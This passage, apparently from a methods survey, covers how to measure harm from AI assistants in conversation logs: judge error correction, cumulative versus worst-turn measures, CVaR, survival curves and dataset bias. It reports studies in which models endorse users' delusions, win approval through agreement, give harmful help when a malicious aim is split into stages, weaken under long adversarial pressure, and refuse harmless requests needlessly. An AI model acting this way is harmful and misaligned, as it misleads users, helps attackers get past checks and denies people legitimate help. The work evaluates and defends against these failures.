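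The validation is limited for rates this low. One person rated 50 conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of these 350 ratings exactly and came within one level on 96%. In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening step discarded about 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of potential. Neither check precisely measures how often Opus rates a harmless conversation as severe. The published rate of severe reality distortion corresponds to about 1,140 conversations. If Opus had wrongly given this rating to 1% of the conversations that passed the screening, those errors would account for about 1,100 of them.

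The summaries describe blatant cases, such as replies confirming a user's belief that relatives or the intelligence services were stalking them, so the real rate is almost certainly above zero, though it could be well below the published rate. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

For conversations with moderate or severe potential, Sharma and colleagues also used Opus to look for signs that the harm had happened. Some users had sent messages drafted by Claude to partners or relatives and regretted it at once, feeling that the words were not their own. Others had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs. The researchers consider the rates of realised harm a probable lower bound, since people may never recognise the harm or never return to report it. However,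 they checked these classifiers on only a handful of positive examples.

The team looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the period, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose even within the riskiest topics, so a change of topics cannot fully explain the increase. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the people leaving ratings may have changed. For example, as models make fewer obvious errors, complaints about errors become rarer and personal conversations make up more of the rated sample.

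The study gave each conversation one rating per scale, so it does not estimate expected cumulative harm. A conversation in which Claude confirms a delusion once may get the same rating as one in which it does so 50 times.

### Why user approval is a poor substitute

Thumbs-up ratings are easy to collect, but they don't reliably identify harmful conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, of all three kinds, got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. It fell well below average only when the log contained signs that users' judgements or actions had been distorted, and those signs often included the user's own regret.

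A thumbs down can reveal harm that a user has noticed, but a reply can still be harmful if it gets a thumbs up. An assistant that agrees with everyone could rank first on approval because of that agreement, even though it harms people. The evidence is limited because only some users leave ratings, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which developers use in training to predict which replies people would prefer. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. For each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, the team chose the reply that the preference model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering replies. The model that graded the replies for disempowerment was noisy, but the result suggests that even a refined measure of approval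 is a poor indicator of this sort of harm.

Other signs of approval can be worse or better guides, depending on the harm. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024) used logs from BlenderBot, a Meta chatbot, to predict how users would react to a reply. They then generated 20 candidate replies at a time and picked the one with the best predicted reaction. Picking the reply most likely to get any answer raised the share of controversial replies from 17% to 24.5%, and of unfriendly ones from 9% to 12.5%. Picking the reply most likely to get a joyful answer lowered those shares to 8.5% and 6%. Users notice rudeness, so their mood is a reasonable guide to it, but mood is a poor guide to harms such as confirming a delusion, which may also leave the user joyful.

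### Yes or no, or how bad

A yes-or-no score is simpler than a graded one, but the result depends on how severe a harm must be to count. Suppose that, in 10,000 conversations each, assistant A has 200 mildly harmful ones and 5 severely harmful ones, while assistant B has 100 and 10. B looks safer if any harm counts (110 cases against 205), but A looks safer if only severe harm counts (5 against 10). On a graded scale where a mild case scores 1, A looks safer if a severe case scores more than 20.

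Grading makes this trade-off explicit, but it gives the judge more boundaries to get wrong. If the judge mistakes 2% of the mild cases for severe ones, the first assistant's severe count rises from 5 to 9 and the second's from 10 to 12, so the second appears to have only a third more severe cases instead of twice as many. An agreement rate of 96% within one level, as in the Claude study, provides little reassurance here, because it counts a mild case rated moderate, or a moderate case rated severe, as agreement.

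### Harm that no single reply contains

Some harm comes from the combination of replies, because ordinary tasks such as collecting facts, drafting a text and adapting it for a recipient can together serve a harmful plan. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* uses 432 malicious scenarios of this kind. Each had to require substantial help from the model, end in something usable rather than general information, and divide naturally into at least three stages. When simulated users stated the whole aim in one request, the model gave harmful help in 10% of conversations for Llama-3.1-8B, 1% for Qwen3-4B and 0% for GPT-5-mini. When they worked through the stages, the shares were 86%, 42% and 14%, respectively.

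HarmAmp gives one verdict on the whole conversation. A judge who scored each reply alone might give every one a zero, making the total zero too. The paper does not measure how often this would happen. But the models refused the stated aim much more often than they refused its parts, which suggests that they did not detect harm in the parts, so a model judging one reply at a time could easily miss it too.

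Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, found that the automated check on a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders missed most of the faults human reviewers found. In one batch of test conversations, the reviewers identified nine recurring faults, of which the check had caught two. In a larger batch, it flagged none of 100 conversations, although the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The check was better at spotting faults visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than faults that required comparing turns, such as losing track of which order the customer was confirming.

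Much of this failure came from the evaluation's design rather than the judge's ability to detect problems. The judge's scoring sheet covered only the user's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, the judge wrote 114 notes describing problems with order confirmations or the shopping cart, and it filed 113 of them under tone of voice. The final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores. To score the harm that each reply adds, a harm judge likewise needs a category for harm spread over several turns and access to the conversation so far.

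### Dividing a conversation's score among its turns

If a judge scores only whole conversations, the analyst may still want to know how much each reply contributed to the harm, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a conversation has a harm score of 3, and its three replies are harmful only when all three are combined. Scoring each reply by the harm it adds to the replies before it gives 0, 0 and 3. Splitting the harm evenly gives 1, 1 and 1. Scoring each reply by how much harm would disappear without it gives 3, 3 and 3, which adds up to three times the actual harm.

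When γ is 1, the way a total harm of 3 is divided among the replies doesn't affect how assistants rank on complete logs, because the total stays the same. The division matters when γ is below 1, because later turns then count for less. With γ at 0.5, scores of 0, 0 and 3 give a discounted total of 0.75, while scores of 1, 1 and 1 give 1.75. The division also matters to a developer who wants to know which reply to change.

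With many scored conversations, an analyst can train a model to predict the final score from the conversation so far, and score each reply by how much it changes the prediction. This method can attribute harm to the wrong replies. For example, suggestions to call a helpline occur mostly in conversations that are already going badly. If the model's predictions don't reflect the earlier signs of distress, the predicted harm will rise when the suggestion appears, and the method will count the suggestion as a cause of harm.

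Delayed signals are also harder to learn from. Pang and colleagues could train a useful classifier on the user's next message, but not on how many messages or words the user wrote in the rest of the conversation.

### Refusals and lost help

Refusals can also harm people. Someone who cannot find out whether two medicines are safe together may be worse off than if they had received an imperfect answer. But if only harmful replies count, an assistant that refuses every request has an expected cumulative harm of zero.

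The size of this cost can decide a comparison. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* also ran conversations with harmless aims that merely sounded sensitive, and counted needless refusals. The paper tested Llama-3.1-8B with several safety filters, including two versions of one from OpenAI:

| Setup | Harmful help, malicious users | Needless refusal, harmless users |
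|---|---|---|
| No filter | 86% | 9% |
| OpenAI filter reading only the user's messages | 30% | 55% |
| OpenAI filter also reading the reply | 37% | 32% |
| TrajSafe, the paper's own monitor | 10% | 12% |

The OpenAI filter does better on harm when it reads only the user's messages. When needless refusals are counted too, and malicious and harmless conversations are equally common, that version is still better only if a needless refusal is less than about a third as bad as harmful help. If harmless conversations are ten times as common, the threshold falls to about a thirtieth. TrajSafe, which can ask about the user's purpose or steer towards a safer answer, did better than either version of the filter on both harm and needless refusals, so reducing harm doesn't have to mean refusing more.

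Refusals, like any other kind of harm, are best reported as a separate expected total so that readers can decide how much weight to give them relative to other harms. Adding them to the harm score without disclosing it would make a cautious assistant and a reckless one look alike.

### When most of the flags are wrong

For a judge that answers yes or no, sensitivity is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it leaves unflagged. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 conversations, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones. The apparent rate of harm is then 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate, and only about 8% of the flagged conversations are harmful.

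Real judges can be much worse than this. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 language models on 2,123 conversations with Replika, a companion chatbot, from screenshots on Reddit. The models had to choose among eight kinds of harm and "no harm". Their accuracy ranged from 26% for Llama-3-8B to 86% for GPT-4o. They wrongly flagged between 3% and 90% of the 465 harmless conversations. The model with the 3% rate, a small version of Qwen3, chose the right category only 53% of the time, so a judge that raises few false alarms can still be inaccurate. Manipulation was the hardest category. Even the model that did best on it was right in only 75% of the cases it labelled as manipulation.

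These error rates would not apply to ordinary traffic. The benchmark includes only conversations that several models had already flagged as unsafe, so its harmless conversations are unusually hard to classify. Some models labeled one of these, a violent role-play, as physical aggression. The human annotator also revised the reference labels after seeing the models' answers, so the labels are not fully independent of those answers.

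### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have long had the same problem with screening tests for rare diseases. The Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978, recovers the true rate from the flagged rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00089 / 0.89, which is 0.1%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula assumes a judge that does better than random guessing. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also does not work for a judge that flags nothing, because the flagged rate then contains no information about the true rate.

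Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language-model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample labelled by both the judge and people. They also show that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, it overstates any true rate below about 9%, and most estimates of serious harm are far lower than that.

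The same idea works for a sum over turns if each reply is scored 0 or 1. If a conversation has *N* replies on average, of which the judge flags *F*, the corrected expected cumulative harm is:

*H* = (*F* − (1 − specificity) × *N*) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The subtraction removes the false alarms. If they were left in, they would act like a small constant added to every score and penalise the assistant with longer conversations. The correction assumes that the judge is equally accurate early and late in a conversation, which an analyst would have to check.

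The correction requires knowing the specificity almost exactly. If the calibration set gives 98.9% instead of 99%, the corrected rate in the example falls below zero. In one illustration, Lee and colleagues need about 200 labelled examples for a confidence interval ten percentage points wide, which is too wide to be useful for a rate of 0.1%. Their variance formula implies that a standard error of 0.02 percentage points would require people to label about 310,000 harmless conversations, which few organisations could afford.

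The interval should also account for conversations that resemble each other. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers make similar points, and it resampled whole papers rather than individual pairs of comments. The equivalent for logs would be to resample users, keeping all of each user's conversations together.

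### When the judge treats assistants differently

Comparing assistants adds another difficulty, because a judge may flag one assistant's style more readily than another's, or score models from its own maker more leniently. Suppose two assistants have a true harm rate of 0.1%, but the judge's specificity is 99% for the first and 98.5% for the second, perhaps because the second writes more emotionally. The flagged rates would be 1.09% and 1.59%, so the second assistant would appear almost 50% more harmful than the first even though their true rates are the same.

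Correcting both assistants' rates with the same calibration makes this worse. If the analyst assumes a specificity of 99% for both, the corrected rates are 0.10% and 0.66%, so the second assistant now looks more than six times as harmful as the first.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same kind of failure in real data, using exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with a shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval far from zero. The judge could hardly distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, but did better with Qwen's.

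Calibrating separately for each model removed the confident error, but the Rogan-Gladen interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, a related method that relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 15 points. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and drawing a weaker conclusion when these differ between models. As Lee and colleagues say, a calibration can be reused when the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, but Fiedler's biology results show that this condition can fail badly.

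For rare harms, it takes less work to have people check only the flagged conversations from each assistant. In the example, 100,000 conversations per assistant produce about 1,090 flags for one and 1,590 for the other, and careful readers would find about 90 real cases in each set. Fewer than 2,700 readings are enough to remove the false difference, but they don't show how much harm the judge missed. Only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations is harmful in this example, so a random check of 1,000 would probably find none, and could not rule out a rate as high as 0.3%. The checked flags therefore give a firm lower bound on the number of harmful conversations for each assistant, but they rank the two correctly only if the judge misses a similar share of the harm in both.

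## Other measures that could be used instead

Expected cumulative harm sums the harm scores of every turn. An analyst can combine the same scores in other ways, and the choice can change which assistant looks safer. The table applies the main alternatives to assistants A and B from the worked example, where B's conversations escalate half as often as A's but stay escalated much longer. Each escalated turn again counts as one unit of harm.

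| Measure | Assistant A | Assistant B | Safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative harm | 0.14 | 0.49 | A |
| Per-turn harm rate | 2.8% | 9.1% | A |
| Any-harm share | 9.1% | 4.8% | B |
| Average score of the worst turn | 0.091 | 0.048 | B |
| Conversations whose last turn is harmful | 2.8% | 2.4% | B |
| Chance that the next turn is the first harmful one, if the conversation continues | 2.5% | 1.25% | B |
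| 95th percentile of total harm | 1 | 0 | B |
| 99th percentile of total harm | 3 | 16 | A |
| Average total harm in the worst 5% of conversations | 2.0 | 9.8 | A |
| Conversations with five harmful turns in a row | 0.08% | 3.2% | A |

### Harmful replies and harmful conversations

The per-turn harm rate is the number of harmful replies divided by the total number of replies. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen reply is harmful, and an analyst can calculate it without joining turns into conversations. It can also require less private information. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which looks for psychological risk factors in conversations, runs its detectors only on the AI's replies, partly to limit the use of what users wrote.

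The rate of harmful replies per turn misleads when harmless turns dilute the harmful ones. Suppose an assistant starts ending every reply with a friendly question, and users respond with small talk. If conversations become twice as long but contain the same number of harmful replies, the rate halves even though users are harmed just as much.

The any-harm share is the proportion of conversations with at least one harmful turn. It doesn't measure how long the harm lasted, which is why B does well on it. If conversations are long enough, the share also approaches 100% for any assistant and no longer separates good assistants from bad ones.

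The two measures can disagree on real model outputs too. Jamil and Schmitt (2026), in *TAF-MED*, gave eight models the same 500 scripted three-turn conversations. In each, a user with a serious medical problem says they plan to treat it without a doctor and keeps asking about medicines. GPT-4o labelled a reply unsafe if it gave advice the user could act on, such as a drug or a dose.

| | Llama 4 Maverick | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
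|---|---|---|
| Unsafe first replies | 55% | 26% |
| Unsafe second replies | 83% | 91% |
| Unsafe third replies | 83% | 86% |
| Unsafe replies per conversation | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Conversations with any unsafe reply | 91% | 97% |

Llama gave more unsafe replies in total, but Gemini gave at least one in more conversations. All the conversations have three turns, so the per-turn rate and the expected total must rank the models the same way. Both favour Gemini, while the any-harm share favours Llama. This reversal is somewhat uncertain because the gap in any-harm share is under seven percentage points, and GPT-4o's labels put that share 4.5 points too low in the 400 conversations that two physicians also labelled. The error may differ between models. Jamil and Schmitt tested bare models rather than deployed assistants.

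Picano and Niyato use a version of the any-harm share in their simulations of users who grow dependent on a chatbot. For each turn *t*, they calculate the percentage of conversations in which the user has reached the harmful stage by that turn. They call this "cumulative harm", though it is not a sum. A user who reaches the harmful stage and recovers counts the same as one who stays there, so the percentage never falls as *t* increases. They point out that it can keep rising while the users' average stage stays stable.

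The measure also depends heavily on how susceptible the users are. One simulated policy, meant to resemble deployed assistants, brought 68% of users to the harmful stage within 30 turns when users of low, medium and high susceptibility were equally common. When 60% had low susceptibility and only 10% high, the figure fell to 55%. Picano and Niyato partly assumed the transition probabilities behind both results, so the results illustrate the measure but are weak evidence about any real chatbot.

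### A bound on the chance of a catastrophic reply

An analyst can also estimate the share of artificial conversations that contain any harm. *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025; accepted at ICLR 2026) does this for conversations about dangerous subjects, using a method called C3LLM.

The main experiments cover 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological dangers and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, the team generated 100 questions related to one harmful request and treated them as the points of a graph. A line joins two questions if a sentence-embedding model places their meanings close together but not nearly identical. A conversation is a random walk on this graph. It starts at one question, and each later question is chosen at random from the neighbours of the current one. The sequence of questions is therefore a Markov process, although the tested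 model's replies can depend on everything said so far. Other versions of the method choose the questions by different rules.

For each scenario and rule, the team drew 50 sequences of questions, put them to the model, and had GPT-4o judge whether any reply was catastrophic. They then used the number of sequences with a catastrophic reply to calculate a 95% confidence interval, using the standard Clopper–Pearson formula, for the probability that a new sequence drawn by the same rule would produce at least one such reply. If none of the 50 sequences does, the interval still runs from 0 to 7.1%.

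The models differed greatly. Under the rule that was hardest on DeepSeek-R1, its median interval across the cybercrime scenarios was 72% to 94%. Amazon's Nova Premier had a median interval of 0% to 7.1% under the same rule. For Claude Sonnet 4, the median interval for chemical and biological scenarios was 0.1% to 10.6% under every rule.

The bound accounts for random variation in which 50 sequences were chosen, but not for differences between those sequences and what real users ask. The way questions are chosen can change the result substantially. In the paper's cybercrime scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4's median interval was 3% to 21% under one rule for choosing questions and 20% to 47% under two others, even though the subjects were the same.

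People do not pick their next message at random from a list, and few ever discuss these subjects. To turn the bound into an estimate for real traffic, an analyst would need to know what share of real conversations resemble the random walks. With a 70% chance of a catastrophic reply in those conversations, there would be seven catastrophic conversations per million if the share were one in 100,000, but only 0.07 per million if it were one in ten million. C3LLM provides no way to tell which share is closer to the truth, and its intervals do not account for GPT-4o's errors as a judge.

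### The worst turn and the last turn

Another option is to score each conversation by its most harmful turn and average these scores over all conversations. If turns are scored only 0 or 1, the result equals the any-harm share, as in the table. With graded scores, it also reflects severity, but it still doesn't reflect how long the harm lasts.

The maximum is also very sensitive to a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly rates 1% of harmless replies as severe, and its errors are independent, about 5% of harmless five-turn conversations and 39% of harmless 50-turn conversations will appear to contain severe harm. An assistant with longer conversations would therefore look worse even if its replies were no more harmful.

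Scoring only the last turn shows the condition in which users leave. It suits harm that the assistant can undo, such as a wrong train time that it corrects before the user sets off, but it is a poor measure of harm that outlasts the correction. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, 2,521 second replies were unsafe, and 495 of them were followed by a safe third reply. Last-turn scoring would count those 495 conversations as safe, although the user had already received the unsafe advice.

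In the example, slightly fewer of B's conversations than A's end in the escalated state, because an escalated conversation has a 20% chance of ending at each turn with A, compared with 5% with B. B's users spend far more turns in the escalated state, but the measure counts only the last turn of each conversation.

### Time to the first harmful turn

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a treatment. The same methods work for the number of turns before a conversation first becomes harmful. Number the turns from 1, and let *T* be the first harmful turn. The hazard at turn *t* is the probability that harm begins there, given that none has occurred before:

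λ(*t*) = P(*T* = *t* | *T* ≥ *t*)

The survival curve gives the probability of getting past turn *t* without harm, which is the product of the chances of getting past each turn:

*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*) = (1 − λ(1)) × (1 − λ(2)) × … × (1 − λ(*t*))

The usual estimate is the Kaplan–Meier curve. It takes the hazard at each turn to be the number of conversations that become harmful at that turn divided by the number that reached it without harm. A conversation that ends without harm is counted only up to its last turn.

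Several studies of language models use this approach. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026) draws Kaplan–Meier curves for the first reply that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3, in conversations of up to ten turns. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, study when a model first abandons a correct answer during eight rounds of pressure. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reduces each curve to the restricted mean survival time, which is the average time until the event or the horizon, whichever comes first. With a horizon of 20 turns, it is 16.3 turns for assistant A and 18.0 for assistant B.

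These measures distinguish an assistant that fails immediately from one that fails after a long time, which the any-harm share cannot do. But they exclude everything after the first harmful turn, so B's average of ten escalated turns per escalated conversation has no effect on its curve.

Early departures by users create a further problem in logs. In the tests by Li and colleagues, a conversation without an error runs to the eighth round. In a log, most conversations end early, and an analyst who uses a Kaplan–Meier curve assumes that they would otherwise have continued with the same hazard as the rest. The curve gives a 38% chance of harm by turn 20 for A and 21% for B, if no user leaves before then. Only 9.1% of A's conversations and 4.8% of B's ever become harmful, because most end long before turn 20. To estimate what happened to actual users, an analyst has to treat leaving as a competing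 outcome, since it rules out later harm in that conversation.

### Harm at each point of a long conversation

Plotting the harm rate at each turn, including turns after the first harmful reply, can show a decline that an overall average hides. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, September 2026) measured this curve for much longer conversations than most tests use. The study tested the open models GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B. A second copy of each model played a user who persistently pursued a harmful aim, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

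Every message in the study counts as a turn, so an 11-turn conversation contains six replies from the tested model and a 101-turn conversation contains 51. In the 11-turn design, both sides wrote two alternative messages at every step, which produced a tree of 2,048 complete conversations. The researchers built ten such trees for each model and opening prompt. A 101-turn tree would be too large to generate, so the researchers ran 2,500 unbranched conversations of that length for each model and prompt.

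| Share of safe replies | Range across models and prompts |
|---|---|
| First reply | 85–100% |
| Reply at turn 11 | 38–61% |
| Reply at turn 101 | 15–44% |

The models' safety ranking could change during a conversation. On one prompt, Llama began with 100% safe replies and GPT-OSS with 90%, but at turn 101 Llama was down to 22% and GPT-OSS to 28%. A test of first replies could therefore favour the model that does worse later. Salmani and Lewis did not set out to rank models, however, and two prompts would be too few for that.

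As the conversations went on, Llama Guard rated more of the simulated user's messages as safe, while the models' replies became less safe. More aggressive requests therefore do not seem to explain the decline. But the simulated user may still pursue the original aim in polite wording, and the classifier can miss this.

The study covers only one medical prompt and one about weapons, it relies on one automatic judge, and its users, who are instructed to keep pressing, never give up. In real logs, the people who reach the fiftieth reply differ from those who left after the second, so a curve of the same shape could come from a change in who is still talking. The study shows that safety can fall steeply under sustained pressure, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

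### The worst share of conversations

When harm is concentrated in a few conversations, an analyst can look at the upper end of the distribution of total harm per conversation. The 95th percentile is the smallest value that at least 95% of conversations do not exceed. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the average total harm in the worst α share of conversations, such as the worst 5%.

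A percentile can fail to reflect rare, severe harm. Only 4.8% of B's conversations ever escalate, so its 95th percentile is 0, while A's is 1. At the 99th percentile, the order reverses, with 16 for B and 3 for A. CVaR avoids this jump because it averages the harm across all conversations beyond the cutoff. All of B's harm falls within its worst 5% of conversations, so its CVaR is its mean harm per conversation, 0.49, divided by 0.05, or 9.8.

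But CVaR gives too little weight to mild harm that affects nearly everyone. Suppose one assistant does 1 unit of harm in every conversation, while another does 1.5 units in 5% of conversations and none in the rest. The second has the worse CVaR at 5%, although it does less than a tenth of the total harm. The estimate also depends on only a small share of the conversations, so it needs very large samples when harm is rare.

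It's unclear how often CVaR would change a ranking in practice. *SHARP* (Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson, 2026) scored 11 models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and argues that averages hide important differences in the worst cases. But the average and the CVaR at 5% ranked the models the same way except for one neighbouring pair. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a worse CVaR (3.78 against 3.50). The prompts were single questions, so the test could not capture long runs of harm like B's, which are the main reason to expect the two rankings to differ.

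CVaR is also harder to express in a Markov decision process. A sum of per-turn scores can reproduce the any-harm share if the state records whether harm has already occurred, because the first harmful turn can then score 1 and every other turn 0. This method does not work for CVaR in general. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single numerical reward at each step cannot express most goals that depend on risk in this way.

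Calculating CVaR recursively matters more for training an assistant than for measuring its harm. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that a recursion can calculate the CVaR of a fixed policy if it also tracks a changing risk level. The same recursion can fail when used to find the best policy. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes that the best policy may have to depend on the history as well as the current state. An analyst with complete logs doesn't need a recursion and can calculate CVaR by sorting the conversations by total harm and averaging the worst ones.

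Shortcuts for estimating rare outcomes exist mainly for single replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws replies from a substitute distribution and reweights them to match the real model. According to the paper, extending this method to conversations requires a model of how users respond.

### Drift and the order of events

Some measures depend on the order of the turns in a conversation. Five harmful turns in a row may matter more than five scattered over a long conversation, because the user hears nothing sensible during the run, though the sum is 5 in both cases. The share of conversations with five harmful turns in a row separates A and B more sharply than any other measure in the table (0.08% for A and 3.2% for B), but it does not count a run of four.

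Drift measures track how a conversation's content changes. They represent each message as a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar numbers for similar meanings. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, define drift at turn *t* as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the user's opening intention and a summary of the conversation at that point. Drift is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction. Li and colleagues instead add up the distances between successive user messages, so their measure includes changes that are later reversed. A conversation that moves from tax to knitting and back to tax ends with almost no drift by the first definition and a lot by the second.

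Neither number measures harm, since people often change the subject for innocent reasons. Greater drift may even predict fewer failures. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt change between two messages sharply raised the chance that a model would abandon its correct answer, but that a large accumulated drift was associated with a lower chance. They suggest that the models adapt, but selection could also explain the result. If a model still gives the correct answer after many abrupt changes, the question is probably one on which it is hard to sway.

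Mishra and colleagues also define a type of harm that exists only across turns, which they call conversational risk accumulation. A conversation shows it if three conditions hold:

- The conversation as a whole violates a policy.
- A judge that sees one turn at a time scores every turn below its alarm threshold.
- Some scoring function that also sees the earlier turns exceeds its own threshold at least once.

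The definition isolates the harm that a per-turn rate misses completely. But it depends on the judge, so a better single-turn judge would leave fewer conversations in the category even if the assistant's behavior didn't change. The last condition is also very weak as written, because a function that gives every conversation the highest score would meet it. To be useful, it would need to limit false alarms.

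To detect such conversations, the team combined drift with two other signals: how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about people and organisations, and whether it is refusing less often. On 1,200 synthetic conversations of equal length, a weighted average of the three scored a harmful conversation above a harmless one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The disclosure signal was sometimes higher in harmless conversations, because those about famous people such as Marie Curie contained more recognisable names than the harmful conversations about invented people.

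A small neural network trained on these and other signals did much better, reaching 92% on 972 conversations that included attacks written by people. Qwen3Guard, a general safety classifier that read the whole conversation, reached 99.7%. These results suggest using drift to choose which conversations to review, then having a judge read those conversations and score the harm.

### Choosing a measure for a decision

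Expected cumulative harm suits a company or regulator trying to reduce total harm. The per-turn rate suits an engineer testing a filter that checks replies one at a time, as long as the filter doesn't change how long people talk.

Some decisions require a count of affected conversations. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) asks in how many conversations a year AI systems encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users who seek support. That count is the any-harm share multiplied by the total number of conversations in which these users seek support, but the paper reports finding no public source with complete data on either. The any-harm share, or the worst turn if severity varies, also suits cases where a single harmful reply causes most of the harm, such as instructions for a weapon.

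Someone deciding when an assistant should bring in a human needs the hazard at each turn, because an average over the whole conversation doesn't show timing. To check whether those interventions work, they could look at the last turn or at how long harmful runs continue.

CVaR is useful for deciding whether to allow an assistant at all in a setting where rare failures would be disastrous. Abhishek and colleagues propose setting a maximum CVaR and excluding every model above it, whatever its average. A hospital could do this first and then choose among the remaining assistants by expected cumulative harm.

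Expected cumulative harm is the best single measure for a general ranking, but publishing the any-harm share and CVaR beside it would prevent a serious misunderstanding. In the example, A has almost twice as many harmful conversations as B, but B's harmful conversations contain, on average, about seven times as many harmful turns as A's. Readers could not learn the first fact from the totals alone, or the second from the any-harm shares alone.

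## Who and what is missing from the logs

An analyst comparing assistants by any of these measures needs logs that fairly represent each assistant's conversations and come from similar users. Real logs rarely meet either condition. Some people never appear in them, some records stop while the harm continues, and different assistants attract different mixes of users. These biases can easily exceed the true differences between assistants, and collecting more conversations in the same way does not reduce them.

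### The public datasets

Companies rarely publish their logs, so outside researchers mostly use three public collections. For *WildChat*, researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website between April 2023 and May 2024. Visitors needed no account, but they had to agree to have their conversations collected and shared. About 205,000 IP addresses contributed just over a million conversations. A later release, *WildChat 4.8M Full*, runs to the end of July 2025 but omits every conversation flagged for sexual content involving minors. The version available without an application omits all toxic conversations, so it would make almost any assistant look safer than it is.

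Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) published *LMSYS-Chat-1M*, a set of a million conversations with 25 models that they collected on their free website from April to August 2023. Visitors could talk to one model, compare two models of their choice, or compare two anonymous models picked at random. They consented by accepting the terms of use. Nearly half the conversations are with Vicuna-13B, a version of the site's default model. Many visitors came to test models, and some groups of near-identical prompts may have come from scripts.

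Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built *ShareChat* by searching the Internet Archive for links through which people had made their conversations public. They found 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude. A conversation is in the dataset only if someone chose to share it and the archive saved the link. An extension from September 2026, *sharetrawl*, has 244,484 shared conversations from nine platforms. Its terms require researchers to delete any conversation that the maintainers report as removed, so the dataset may gradually lose conversations that people regret sharing.

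Each method of collection probably biases the measured harm in a different direction. Free, anonymous access attracts people looking for explicit content, which raises the measured harm. People in a private crisis are likely to avoid a website that publishes what they type, which lowers it. Collecting only conversations that users chose to share could raise or lower it, since people hide embarrassing conversations but also pass around outrageous replies. OpenAI's moderation tool, which labels offensive or dangerous text, flagged 5.2% of the replies in WildChat, 4.1% in a small sample of LMSYS-Chat-1M and 3.2% in ShareChat. Yan and colleagues attribute ShareChat's lower rates to users' choices about what to share.

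### When assistants attract different users

Users can differ greatly even on a single website. The table, calculated from Zheng and colleagues' counts, shows the share of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations in which the moderation tool flagged a user's message or a model's reply.

| Model | Conversations | Flagged user message | Flagged reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
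| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |

The share of conversations with flagged replies was about eight times as high for Vicuna-33B as for Vicuna-13B, but Vicuna-33B's users also sent flagged messages seven times as often. GPT-4 looks slightly worse than GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the gap is within sampling error. When Zheng and colleagues gave those two models the same 50 jailbreak prompts, designed to trick a model into breaking its rules, each model gave flagged replies to 34% of them.

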